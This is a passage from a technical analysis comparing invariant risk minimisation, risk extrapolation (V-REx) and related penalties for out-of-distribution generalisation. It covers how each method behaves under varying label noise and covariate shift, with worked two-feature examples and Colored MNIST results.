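Whether noise is even also depends on the loss. Suppose the noise in Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability at one input, and at another it is 0 with probability ¾ and 2 or −2 with probability ⅛ each. The variance is 1 at both inputs, so the noise is even under squared error. Under absolute error, the irreducible error is 1 at the first input and 0.5 at the second.

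The same can happen in classification with more than two classes. If the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 at one input and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at another, the best guess is wrong 40% of the time at both, but the irreducible cross-entropy is 0.67 at the first and 0.95 at the second. Most classifiers are trained on cross-entropy, so equal best-case error rates do not show that the noise is even in the sense V-REx needs.

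### The risk of the invariant predictor

Let f* be the predictor that makes the best possible prediction from the invariant features. Its expected loss at h is ν_e(h), so its risk is the average of that quantity over the environment's own inputs:

R_e(f*) = E_e[ν_e(h)].

Here E_e is the average over the values of h in environment e. The difference in risk between two environments splits into two parts:

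R_1(f*) − R_2(f*) = E_1[ν_1(h) − ν_2(h)] + (E_1[ν_2(h)] − E_2[ν_2(h)]).

The part with ν_1 − ν_2 measures how much the irreducible error changes at a given input. The part in parentheses measures the effect of a change in how often easy and hard inputs occur.

For example, suppose the best possible reading of a scan is wrong 5% of the time for sharp scans and 25% of the time for blurred ones. A clinic where 30% of scans are blurred has an error rate of 11%, and one where 60% are blurred has an error rate of 17%, even though both use the same rule and no better rule exists. The rates can also differ when the mix of scans is the same. If 30% of scans are blurred in both clinics, but careless labelling in one raises its error rates to 10% for sharp scans and 30% for blurred ones, its overall rate is 16% instead of 11%.

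The risks of f* must be equal if the noise is even across environments and either the noise is also even across inputs or the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because differences in the noise and in the feature distribution can cancel. For example, a clinic with 60% blurred scans but better labelling, with error rates of 2% on clear scans and 17% on blurred ones, would also have an overall error rate of 11%.

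The identity shows that equal risks are a different condition from an invariant distribution of Y given the features. An invariant distribution does not guarantee equal risks, as the example of Kamath and colleagues and the two clinics with the same labelling both show. The shape of the noise can also change between environments without affecting the squared-error risk, as long as its variance stays the same. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) are therefore not quite right when they write, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, that IRM relies on an invariant mean of Y given the features while V-REx relies on the strictly stronger condition that the whole distribution is invariant. The distinction does not matter in the model they analyse, where the invariant features and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment.

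Colored MNIST satisfies every version of the assumption by construction. Its label noise is a constant 25%, so the irreducible cross-entropy given shape is always 0.56, and would be even if one environment contained more sevens than another. A classifier that follows colour with 85% confidence has risks of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two training environments. Its average risk of 0.42 is lower than the shape classifier's. Because its risks are unequal, however, the shape classifier has the lower V-REx objective once λ exceeds about 19. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence of how V-REx behaves when some environments or images are inherently harder than others. In that case V-REx penalises f*, because risk alone does not separate poor fit from unavoidable noise.

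### Penalties on other variances

Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), the method of Xie and colleagues, uses the standard deviation of the risks instead of their variance. It also comes from robust optimisation with weights that may be negative. MM-REx sets a lower limit on each weight, whereas RVP limits how far the weights as a whole may be from equal. The worst weights within that limit deviate from 1/m in proportion to how far each risk is from the average, and the worst case is

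average risk + λ × (standard deviation of the risks),

where λ grows with the permitted distance. With two environments, this is the same as MM-REx with λ = 1 − 2q_min. With more environments, the λ that matches a given q_min depends on the predictor.

RVP and V-REx both penalise unequal risks, but RVP's penalty shrinks more slowly as the risks converge. In the example with σ2² = 1 and σ2² = 3, RVP with λ = 1,000 leaves a weight of 0.01 on X2, compared with 0.16 for V-REx. Rescaling the loss doesn't require changing λ in RVP, but in V-REx, λ must be doubled if the loss is halved.

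The standard deviation has the same units as the risk, so λ can have a statistical meaning. If the training environments are a random sample of all environments, Xie and colleagues suggest λ = 1.96/√m for m training environments, or 1.13 for three. The objective is then an approximate upper bound, with 97.5% confidence, on the average risk over all environments. Eastwood and colleagues instead aim to bound the risk in a single new environment. If risks are normally distributed across environments, their method has the same form as RVP, and λ = 1.96 gives a bound that holds in 97.5% of environments. However, a standard deviation estimated from three environments is very imprecise, and neither value of λ is large enough to make the risks equal.

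The conditional variance penalty in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) does not use environment labels. It needs several observations of the same object with the same label, such as photographs of one person. The penalty is the variance of the prediction, or of the loss, within each group. In their model, the features that matter depend only on the label and the object's identity, so any variation within a group comes from "style", such as lighting or posture.

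In the two-feature model, a group would consist of repeated measurements with the same X1 and Y but new noise in X2. The variance of the prediction within a group is b²σ2², which is zero for the causal predictor however noisy Y is. The penalty therefore does not need even noise, but it does need grouped data. In one of their simulations, 500 grouped observations among 20,000 were enough to cut the test error under a style shift from about 51% to almost zero. For logistic regression on images that depend linearly on style, they prove that with an infinite penalty weight and enough data, the method reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large style shifts. Ordinary pooled training has unbounded loss under the same shifts.

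*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) penalises differences between environments in the variance of their gradients. It computes the gradient of the loss separately for each training example, then takes the variance of each component within each environment. With cross-entropy and two classes, the gradient with respect to the classifier's constant term is the predicted probability minus the label. The mean square of this gradient is the squared-error risk, so for this component Fishr is essentially V-REx with a different loss. For the weight on a feature z, the gradient is multiplied by z, so Fishr compares squared errors weighted by z². Ramé and colleagues call this a "feature-adaptive" version of V-REx. On Colored MNIST, Fishr reduced the gap between the risks in the two training environments from about 0.1 under ERM to 0.002, without penalising that gap directly.

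Because of this weighting by z, Fishr can penalise a causal predictor even when V-REx does not. The table below shows each penalty for the causal predictor in the two-feature model, using a representation that keeps only X1 and a constant term.

| Method | What it compares | Must be equal across environments for a zero penalty |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Effect of rescaling the predictions, which should be zero | Nothing |
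| V-REx, MM-REx and RVP | Average loss in each environment | σY² |
| Conditional variance of the prediction | Predictions for the same object and label | Nothing |
| Fishr | Variance of the gradients in each environment | σY² and σ1² |

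## Noise that differs between environments: which predictor is selected

The causal predictor always has a zero penalty under IRM, but under V-REx its penalty is zero only if σY² is the same in every environment. Other predictors may also have a zero penalty, and a lower risk, so this alone doesn't determine which predictor each method selects. The two-feature model is simple enough to solve exactly for every way the variances can change.

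At large λ, V-REx selects the predictor with the lowest average risk among those whose risks are equal. Let Δ stand for the difference in a variance between two environments. The two risks are equal if

(a + b − 1)²Δσ1² + (1 − b)²ΔσY² + b²Δσ2² = 0.

IRM selects the predictor with the lowest total risk among those that lie on every environment's ellipse:

(a + b)(a + b − 1)σ1² − b(1 − b)σY² + b²σ2² = 0.

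If the noise is normally distributed, a linear predictor that passes this test also satisfies the original IRM constraint.

V-REx depends only on changes in the variances between environments, and each change is multiplied by a square. If only one variance changes, its multiplier must be zero. IRM's condition also includes the variances that stay the same, and some of its multipliers can be negative, so its terms can cancel.

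### One variance at a time

When only σ2² changes, V-REx selects the causal predictor, as in the earlier example where σ2² is 1 and 3. IRM's condition can hold at two values of σ2² only if b = 0, which leaves the causal predictor and the zero predictor. The zero predictor has the higher risk. Eastwood and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 environments, fixing σ1² at 1 and σY² at 2 and drawing σ2 from a log-normal distribution. As they tuned their method to guard against increasingly high risks, its coefficients approached 1 on X1 and 0 on X2.

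If only σ1² changes, V-REx requires a + b = 1. The risk along that line is (1 − b)²σY² + b²σ2², which is lowest at b = σY²/(σY² + σ2²). IRM and ERM select the same mixture of X1 and X2, because it is the best predictor in each environment. The mixture's penalty is zero under both V-REx and IRM, so λ makes no difference. With σY² = σ2² = 1, both coefficients are ½ and the risk is ½, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

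If only σY² changes, V-REx requires b = 1. X2 contains NY, so NY then drops out of the error, which becomes −aX1 − N2. The risk is smallest at a = 0, which gives the anti-causal predictor. In the disease example, the symptom reflects all causes of the disease, including unmeasured ones, so a prediction based on the symptom has the same error however much the unmeasured causes vary. IRM requires b to be 0 or 1. The causal predictor has b = 0, but there can also be a solution with b = 1, which has a lower risk in some cases.

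### Which predictor each method selects

| Variances that change | V-REx at large λ | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| σ2² | Causal | Causal |
| σ1² | Mixture, b = σY²/(σY² + σ2²) | The same mixture |
| σ1² and σ2² | Causal | Causal |
| σY² | Anti-causal | Causal, or X2 minus a fraction of X1 |
| σ1² and σY², in proportion | Anti-causal | Causal |
| σY² and σ2² | No predictor has equal risks | Causal |
| All three | No predictor has equal risks | Causal |

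Except in the proportional case, the rows with two or three variances assume enough environments for the variances to vary independently. Three environments are enough for IRM, which requires the three multipliers, weighted by the variances, to sum to zero in each environment. If the variances in the three environments are linearly independent, all three multipliers must be zero, which leaves only the causal predictor and the zero predictor. V-REx depends on differences between environments, so it may need a fourth environment when all three variances change.

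With only two environments, the IRM column can be wrong. Suppose σ1² stays at 6.25 while σY² goes from 2 to 6 and σ2² from 1 to 2. The predictor 0.15X1 + 0.80X2 (with the first coefficient rounded) satisfies IRM's condition in both environments. Its risks are 0.74 and 1.54, compared with 2 and 6 for the causal predictor, so IRM selects it even though it relies mainly on the effect, X2.

Where no predictor has equal risks, V-REx still returns something, namely the predictor whose risks vary least. If σY² and σ2² vary independently of each other, the variance of the risks is

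(1 − b)⁴Var(σY²) + b⁴Var(σ2²),

where Var is taken across environments. The minimum is where b/(1 − b) equals the cube root of Var(σY²)/Var(σ2²). If σY² has eight times the variance of σ2² across environments, for example, b is 2/3. The weight on the effect then depends on how much the noise levels happen to differ among the training environments, and has nothing to do with the causal structure.

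Eastwood and colleagues list the equal-risk solutions for the same seven cases, and their list agrees with the table except where only σ1² changes. For that case they give the causal predictor if σY < σ2, the anti-causal predictor if σY > σ2, and any mixture of the two if σY = σ2. This appears to be a mistake, because it compares only the two ends of the line a + b = 1. When σY² = σ2² = 1, the risk is 1 at both ends but ½ at the midpoint.

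The paper's theorem supports the conclusion that the mixture is selected. On this line, the excess risk over the causal predictor is −b(2 − b)σY² + b²σ2². This is equal in every environment and negative for every small positive b, so the theorem's condition for recovering the causal predictor fails. The paper's summary table lists this case as one where both V-REx and IRM can recover the causal predictor under further assumptions. In the two-feature model, recovery would require σY² to be zero.

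### V-REx when the noise in Y doubles

In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where σ1² and σY² go from 10 to 20 and σ2² stays at 1, the causal predictor's risks of 10 and 20 have an average of 15 and a variance of 25. The anti-causal predictor has a risk of 1 in both environments. Their V-REx objectives are therefore

15 + 25λ for the causal predictor, and 1 for the anti-causal predictor.

V-REx prefers the anti-causal predictor at every λ, and a larger λ only increases the gap.

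The penalty also makes V-REx rely more on X2 than ERM does. The weight on X2 is 0.94 under ERM, and under V-REx it rises to 0.98 at λ = 1,000 and 0.99 at λ = 100,000, while the weight on X1 shrinks towards zero. IRMv1 moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Whether this matters depends on what changes after training. The table below gives the risk in four possible test environments, all with σ1² = 10.

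| Test environment | Causal | ERM | V-REx at large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| σY² = 10, σ2² = 1 | 10 | 0.92 | 1 |
| σY² = 10, σ2² = 10 | 10 | 8.8 | 10 |
| σY² = 10, σ2² = 100 | 10 | 88 | 100 |
| σY² = 1,000, σ2² = 1 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 1 |

When σ2² rises to 100, the predictor V-REx selects has ten times the causal predictor's risk and is somewhat worse than ERM's. But the causal predictor fails instead when σY² rises to 1,000.

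Eastwood and colleagues use the second possibility to defend methods that equalise risk. If σY² is unbounded, so is the causal predictor's risk, while the anti-causal predictor's risk stays at σ2². They conclude that such methods suit someone who wants stable performance, and that IRM suits someone who wants to find the causes. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the problem by definition, since they bound σY² but not interventions on X2.

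If σY² and σ2² both have known upper bounds, neither the causal nor the anti-causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose σY² can be at most 20, σ2² can be at most 100, and σ1² can take any value. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk then has b = 20/(20 + 100) = 1/6 and a = 5/6. Its worst-case risk is 16.7, compared with 20 for the causal predictor and 100 for the anti-causal one. The causal predictor is the limiting case where σ2² has no upper bound, and the anti-causal predictor is the limiting case where σY² has none. Because σ2² is 1 in both training environments, they contain no information about its upper bound, so someone who knows the application has to supply it.

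*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that V-REx does poorly when the noise in Y varies between environments, but argues that ruling out interventions on Y is not overly restrictive. That seems optimistic for data from several hospitals or teams of annotators, where label quality is especially likely to differ.

V-REx can also select a spurious predictor at every λ when the noise is the same in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for a model in which the spurious features have a different mean in each environment but the same variance. If there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, and the means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses the spurious features has the same risk in every environment and a lower average risk than the best invariant predictor. This failure comes from having too few environments. In the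 example with variances 10 and 20, adding more environments of the same kind would not help, because the anti-causal predictor's risk is 1 in all of them.

IRM selects the causal predictor in this example, but *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that IRM is not designed to match the whole distribution of Y in a new environment. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and someone uses the average training variance of 15 to put a 95% interval of ±7.6 around each prediction. The interval contains the true value 98% of the time in the first environment and 91% in the second, but only 55% in a new environment where σY² is 100.

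### When IRM selects the effect

IRM can fail when σY² is the only variance that changes, as the earlier example of X2 − 0.11X1 showed. Its condition then allows b = 1, and what remains is

a(a + 1)σ1² + σ2² = 0.

This has a solution if σ1² is at least four times σ2², that is, if the cause varies widely and the effect is a fairly precise measurement of Y. With σ1² = 6.25 and σ2² = 1, the solutions are a = −0.2 and a = −0.8, and a = −0.2 has the lower risk.

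Let σY² be 2 in one environment and 6 in the other. The predictor −0.2X1 + X2 equals 0.8X1 + NY + N2, so its error is 0.2X1 − N2. This error is uncorrelated with the prediction for any σY², because 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.25 = 1 offsets σ2² = 1. If the noise is normally distributed, Y given the prediction also has variance 1.25 in both environments. The predictor would therefore also pass a stricter test that compared the whole distribution.

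The predictor −0.2X1 + X2 has a risk of 1.25 in both environments. The causal predictor has risks of 2 and 6, averaging 4, so IRM selects −0.2X1 + X2. If σ2² then rises to 100 while σY² is 2, the risk of IRM's predictor is about 100. In that environment, ERM's predictor, 0.2X1 + 0.8X2, has a risk of 64, and the causal predictor has a risk of 2. IRM does worse than ERM here, even though it satisfies its constraint exactly.

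The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues does not apply here because the environments are not in general position. The gradient of the risk with respect to a and b is

(2(a + b − 1)σ1², 2(a + b − 1)σ1² − 2(1 − b)σY² + 2bσ2²).

When b = 1, the σY² term disappears. At a = −0.2, the gradient is (−2.5, −0.5) in both environments, so the gradients span one dimension instead of the two that the theorem requires.

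When there are only two environments, such a solution does not require an exact coincidence. If σ1² also rises, from 6.25 to 7, the solution moves slightly, to about −0.27X1 + 1.03X2. Its risks are 1.42 and 1.47, so IRM still selects it over the causal predictor. Geometrically, the ellipses of the two environments cross near this point, and a small change in either ellipse moves the crossing without removing it. A third environment that differs in some other respect is needed to exclude such predictors. An environment with σ2² = 2 would rule out the original solution, −0.2X1 + X2, and leave only the causal predictor and the zero predictor.

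IRM does not have this problem when σ1² and σY² double together. With b = 1, the condition gives a = −0.11 in the environment where both variances are 10, and a = −0.05 where both are 20. No solution that uses the effect satisfies the condition in both environments. IRM's success in the best-known example therefore depends on the variance of the cause changing along with the noise in Y.

### Yes-or-no labels

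The noise in a numerical target Y can grow without changing the mean of Y given its causes, but the noise in a yes-or-no label cannot, because that mean determines the label's whole distribution.

In a version of Colored MNIST, one environment might flip 25% of the labels and the other 10%, perhaps because one team of annotators was more careful. When the shape indicates a 1, the label is 1 with probability 75% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so the optimal log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 9 ≈ 2.20. No single classifier based on shape is optimal in both environments, so shape fails the IRM constraint even though it is the true cause of the label.

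Arjovsky and colleagues exclude this case, since they count an intervention as valid only if it leaves the expected value of Y given its causes unchanged. Their allowance for varying noise is therefore of little use in classification, where IRM needs label noise to be equal across environments, much as V-REx does.

Suppose also that the colour disagrees with the label in 15% of cases in both environments. The best log-odds given the colour are 1.73 in both, so colour satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier based on colour has a cross-entropy of 0.42 in both, so it also satisfies V-REx's constraint. The best single classifier based on shape has risks of 0.58 and 0.35. Both methods would choose colour, which has the lower average risk, and would be right only 10% of the time in the usual test environment, where 90% of the colours are reversed. This is the classification counterpart of the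 case where only σY² changes, except that here IRM fails whatever the other noise levels are.

As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the label that shape indicates is the more likely one in both environments, but its probability differs between them. A predictor based on shape would therefore satisfy IRM if the loss were the error rate. However, the error rate has no useful gradient for training a network, and the losses used in its place reward accurate probabilities.

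Noise in the measurement of an invariant feature causes similar trouble. In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) reduce Colored MNIST to two features, shape and colour, each −1 or 1. The label differs from shape 10% of the time in both training environments, and from colour 20% of the time in one and 25% in the other. They then add random noise to both features, with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in the first environment and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the second. Their predictors are linear and the loss is half the squared error.

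The best coefficient on shape alone is now 0.8/1.05 = 0.762 in the first environment and 0.8/1.03 = 0.777 in the second. The difference is only 2%, but it means shape no longer satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. Jin and colleagues report that the noise made IRMv1 rely more on colour for λ between about 1,000 and 41 million. They also report that when λ is infinite, both IRMv1 and V-REx end up at the zero predictor, whose loss is 0.5 in every environment, compared with 0.18 for the best predictor based on shape.

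An exact calculation supports the part of this diagnosis that says shape fails, but not the part that says the predictor collapses to zero. The two IRM ellipses cross at the zero predictor, and because they are closed curves, they must cross again. The second crossing is at about 0.42 × shape + 0.46 × colour, which has a much lower loss. V-REx also has a better option than zero, since 0.8 × shape + 0.4 × colour has a loss of 0.21 in both environments. With exact optimisation, both methods would therefore keep a predictor that uses colour. This may be worse than a collapse, because a predictor that always outputs zero is easier to notice.

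### Simulations with ten causes and ten effects

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests V-REx on the larger simulations that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. When the noise in Y varies, its variance is 0.04, 4 and 25 in the three training environments, and the noise in the effects has variance 1. When the noise in the effects varies, its variance takes those three values, and the noise in Y has variance 1. The table below gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, averaged over seven trials. The correct weight on every effect is zero.

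| What varies | Hidden common cause? | Causes: IRM | Causes: V-REx | Effects: IRM | Effects: V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | No | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Noise in the effects | Yes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Noise in Y | No | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 19 |
| Noise in Y | Yes | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 47 |

As the two-feature model predicts, the two methods do about equally well when the noise in the effects varies. When the noise in Y varies, V-REx's errors on the effects are about 190 and 470 times as large as IRM's. IRM's own errors on the effects are roughly 100 and 17 times as large as when the noise in Y is constant, but it still gives the effects little weight.

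V-REx's errors may be large because of the weight it puts on X2. If X2 = wY + N2, this weight must be 1/w to cancel the noise in Y, which is large when w is small. The simulations draw w at random, so some of these weights may be far above 1.

In the other four set-ups, the methods receive a linear mixture of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. When the noise in Y varies, V-REx's reported errors on the causes are 7.8 without a hidden common cause and 8.4 with one, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for IRM. The reported errors on the effects are zero for every method, even those that do badly elsewhere. Mixing the inputs should not make the effects easier to identify, so the zeros probably reflect how the code assigns the errors, and the figures for the causes may well include errors on the effects too. Subtracting a baseline for the noise in each environment did not fix V-REx in any of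 these simulations.

In the 2019 paper on IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues swap the meanings of "homoskedastic" and "heteroskedastic". They call the noise in Y "homoskedastic" in the set-ups where its variance differs between environments, and "heteroskedastic" in those where it is fixed at 1. An early version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes the swap in a footnote and adds that the code for the IRM experiments uses the names correctly. A reader who applied the 2019 definitions to the results here would wrongly conclude that V-REx fails when the noise in the effects varies, which is the case it handles well.

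## Covariate shift: when equalising risk helps and when it misleads

A predictor's risk can differ between environments just because some contain a larger share of difficult inputs, as with the clinics that had different shares of blurred scans. V-REx penalises this difference, but the IRM constraint does not. The penalty can help or do harm, depending on why the inputs are difficult.

### Pure covariate shift

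Under pure covariate shift, a model flexible enough to represent the mean of Y given the inputs is optimal in every environment, and it satisfies IRM's invariance constraint without dropping any feature. It also has the lowest average risk, so ERM learns it too. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds that the two methods need similar amounts of data to learn it. IRM has no advantage over ERM in this case, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge.

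If the model is too simple, IRM can be worse than ERM. Suppose that Y = X² exactly and the model is a straight line through the origin, wX. In one environment X is uniform between 0 and 1, and in the other it is uniform between 1 and 2. The best slope under squared error is E[X³]/E[X²], which is

(1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75 in the first environment and (15/4)/(7/3) ≈ 1.61 in the second.

X determines Y completely, so nothing is spurious. The slopes differ because each line approximates a different stretch of the same curve. But IRMv1 penalises any difference in the best scaling of the predictions, whatever its cause. Only a slope of zero avoids the penalty in both environments.

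ERM's slope is 1.5, with a total risk of 0.4. Once λ exceeds about 7.4, the slope that minimises the IRMv1 objective is close to zero, and the total risk is about 6.4. V-REx happens to keep ERM's slope, because that slope has a risk of 0.2 in both environments. With X² as an extra input, the model could satisfy both penalties with no error. A large IRMv1 penalty can therefore mean either that the model uses a spurious feature or that it is not flexible enough.

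### How V-REx shifts a model's effort

Let L(x) be a predictor's expected loss at input x. Under pure covariate shift L is the same function in every environment, so the difference in risk between two environments is

R_1 − R_2 = Σ_x [P_1(x) − P_2(x)] L(x).

V-REx pushes the difference in risk between environments towards zero by making the loss at inputs that are more common in one environment match the loss at inputs that are more common in the other. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives an example in which X can be 0, 1 or 2, and one environment has twice as many zeros as another and correspondingly fewer ones. The risks are equal only if the average loss is the same at 0 as at 1. ERM and IRM would instead divide a model's limited capacity between zeros and ones according to how often they occur.

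The paper also works through an extreme case of limited capacity, in which the model receives no input. Inputs are either "costly" or "cheap", and the model can vary only how often it predicts each label. Suppose predicting "cheap" for a costly input has a loss of 3, the opposite mistake has a loss of 1, and costly inputs make up 5% of one training environment and 15% of the other. ERM produces a model that always predicts "cheap", with risks of 0.15 and 0.45. Group DRO, which minimises the larger of the two risks, produces the same model.

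At large λ, V-REx predicts "cheap" a quarter of the time. Its risk is 0.75 in both training environments and in every other mixture of the two kinds of input, which is the lowest worst-case risk possible. ERM's risk is 2.7 if 90% of inputs are costly, but it is lower than V-REx's as long as costly inputs stay below 25%.

High-capacity networks can also benefit from extra weight on rare inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites Waterbirds, a bird photograph dataset where group DRO considerably improved accuracy on rare combinations of bird and background, even though the network could classify every training image correctly.

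### Colored MNIST with unequal mixtures

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tests the idea on three variants of Colored MNIST. All three keep the original link between colour and label and add a second difference between the environments:

- Class imbalance changes the share of images that show the digits 0 to 4.
- Digit imbalance changes the share that show 1, 2, 6 or 7, after removing 0 and 5.
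- Colour imbalance uses two shades of red and two of green, and changes the share of each shade.

The parameter p sets the degree of imbalance. At p = 0.5 there is none, and at p = 0 the two training environments share no classes, digits or shades. With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for the original task, V-REx was clearly more accurate than IRM in all three variants.

IRM might have done badly only because those settings no longer suited it. To check, the experimenters drew 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p, varying the network size, learning rate, penalty weight and penalty timing. They counted how many combinations exceeded 50% test accuracy. The table gives the results for strong imbalance.

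| Variant | p | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 23.7% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 0% | 2.0% |

V-REx beat IRM, but its success rates were low. About 15 of the 340 combinations worked under class imbalance and about 7 under colour imbalance, even though a combination needed only 50% accuracy to count as working and a perfect shape classifier scores 75%. Someone without test data would have little chance of picking a combination that worked. When there was little imbalance, IRM had the higher success rate. In that setting, V-REx more often learned a rule such as "the opposite of what the colour indicates", which does well at test for the wrong reason and was not counted as a success.

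IRM's failures must come from the IRMv1 penalty or the training, since the IRM constraint itself does not explain them. In all three variants, the label matches the shape 75% of the time in both training environments, so a shape classifier satisfies the constraint however unequal the mixtures are.

These variants also suit V-REx unusually well because the label noise is 25% for every digit. If a network has a higher loss on some digits than on others, it has not yet learned to recognise those digits, and giving them more weight in training will help.

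In the paper's experiments with simulated robots, a controller received noisy readings of the robot's state, plus clean copies of one or two of them multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test. The copies were more informative than the noisy readings, but their scale was unreliable. Both the mix of situations and the difficulty of predicting rewards varied as the robot moved, so V-REx could have gained from the first and lost from the second. It did better than IRM and ERM on both tasks, averaged over ten runs, after tuning on a third task. The experiments do not separate the two effects, so they show only that the gain outweighed the loss on these tasks.

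### Easy and hard inputs

V-REx does not distinguish between a loss that is high because the model fits badly and one that is high because the target is noisy. Suppose the best possible prediction from shape is wrong 10% of the time for easy images and 40% of the time for hard ones, and easy images make up 80% of one environment and 20% of the other. The noise then depends on whether an image is easy or hard, but not on which environment it comes from.

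For a model that uses only shape, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.33 on easy images and 0.67 on hard ones. More capacity cannot lower the 0.67, so the model can equalise the risks only by getting worse on easy images. At large λ, V-REx would push the model to give the likelier label a probability of 0.51 on easy images instead of the correct 0.90. A probability of 0.999 would also equalise the risks, since extreme overconfidence raises the loss by the same amount. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that V-REx can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

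A spurious feature gives the model another way to bring the risks together. The error rates of the shape rule are

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the first environment, and

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34 in the second.

Suppose a colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in the first environment and 30% of the time in the second. The colour and shape rules both have an average error of 25%, but the variance of the errors is 0.0025 for colour and 0.0081 for shape, so V-REx selects colour for any λ above zero. If the loss is cross-entropy and the colour rule is always 75% confident, the shape rule has the lower average risk (0.50 against 0.56), but V-REx still selects colour once λ exceeds about 8. A moderate penalty can therefore stop a model from using an invariant feature that it would have used without the penalty.

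The IRM constraint gives the right answer here because the distribution of the label given the shape is the same in both environments, while its distribution given the colour differs.

This failure requires both noise that varies across inputs and a mix of images that differs between environments. This follows from the earlier identity for the invariant predictor's risk. The two-feature model cannot reproduce the failure because its noise variance σY² is the same at every value of X1.

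Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) study this combination of uneven noise and invariant covariate shift in *Weighted Risk Invariance*. In their example of the shift, hospitals have different shares of smokers among their patients. A smoker's risk of lung cancer may be the same in every hospital, even if the way lung cancer relates to the rest of the patient's record differs. They consider this more realistic than assuming that the diagnosis relates to the whole record in the same way everywhere.

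Their illustration has one invariant feature, Z, and the label is 1 if Z plus standard normal noise is above zero, so inputs near zero are hard to classify and those far from zero are easy. Z has a standard deviation of 2 in one training environment and ½ in the other, so the best rule based on Z is wrong about 15% and 35% of the time, respectively, close to the figures for the shape rule above. A second feature follows the label with different precision in the two environments, and its relationship to the label reverses at test. With 10,000 points per environment, neither V-REx nor IRM learned to rely on Z alone. However, Wong and colleagues chose the penalty weights roughly by eye, and report that V-REx gave an "absurd solution" at larger weights than their chosen value of 1.

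### Weighted risk invariance

Wong and colleagues propose comparing the environments as though they had the same mix of invariant features. For a pair of environments i and j, they weight each example from i by how common its invariant features are in j, and the other way round:

R_ij(f) = E_i[p_j(h) · loss(f(X), Y)],

where h is the value of the invariant features and p_j is their density in environment j. Weighted risk invariance (WRI) then minimises

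Σ_e R_e(f) + λ Σ_{i≠j} (R_ij(f) − R_ji(f))².

If f uses only the invariant features and has expected loss L(h) at h, then R_ij and R_ji are both the sum over h of p_i(h)p_j(h)L(h). The order of i and j makes no difference, so the penalty is zero however uneven L is. With easy and hard images, the weighted risks of the shape rule are

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the first environment, and

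0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the second.

If colour is as unreliable on easy images as on hard ones, the weighted risks of the colour rule are 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064 and 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096. These risks differ, so WRI penalises colour but not shape. If every example had equal weight, the WRI penalty would be the same as the V-REx penalty up to a constant.

Other weights have the same property. One could leave the second environment unweighted and weight each example in the first by p_2(h)/p_1(h), which is ¼ for easy images and 4 for hard ones. The shape rule's weighted risk in the first environment would then be 0.34, the same as its ordinary risk in the second. But these ratios can become very large for inputs that are rare in the first environment, which makes the estimates noisy, and the ratios are undefined for inputs that never occur there. The product weights stay moderate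 and exclude any input that appears in only one environment.

The weights must depend only on the invariant features. The usual correction for covariate shift uses the density of the whole input, which here includes colour. Since colour depends on the label, weighting by it would change how often each label occurs for a given shape, and the shape rule could stop being invariant in the weighted data.

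### The weighted penalty in the two-feature model

The effect of the weights is easy to calculate in the two-feature model. X1 is the invariant feature, and its noise terms do not depend on it, so the weighted risks of the predictor aX1 + bX2 are equal if

(1 − b)²ΔσY² + b²Δσ2² = 0,

where Δ is again the difference in a variance between the environments. The V-REx condition has the additional term (a + b − 1)²Δσ1², and with few environments this term can cancel against the others. Suppose σY² is 10 in both environments, while σ1² rises from 10 to 40 and σ2² falls from 4 to 1. The predictor 0.54X1 + 0.67X2 then has a risk of 3.3 in both environments, because the increase due to X1 offsets the decrease due to X2. At large λ, V-REx selects this predictor or its equally good counterpart 0.12X1 + 0.67X2. If σ2² later rises to 100, the risk of either is about 46, compared with 10 for the causal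 predictor. WRI requires b = 0 and selects the causal predictor.

Wong and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. If there are more environments than spurious features, and the environments differ enough, then any linear predictor whose weighted risks are equal across environments does not use the spurious features. They prove that the environments almost always differ enough if the weights are density ratios, but only conjecture this for the product weights they use in practice.

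The theorem also assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance at every input and in every environment. The main reason to use WRI is that noise can vary across inputs, and for that case the paper proves only that predictors free of spurious features pass the test. A predictor that uses spurious features might pass too.

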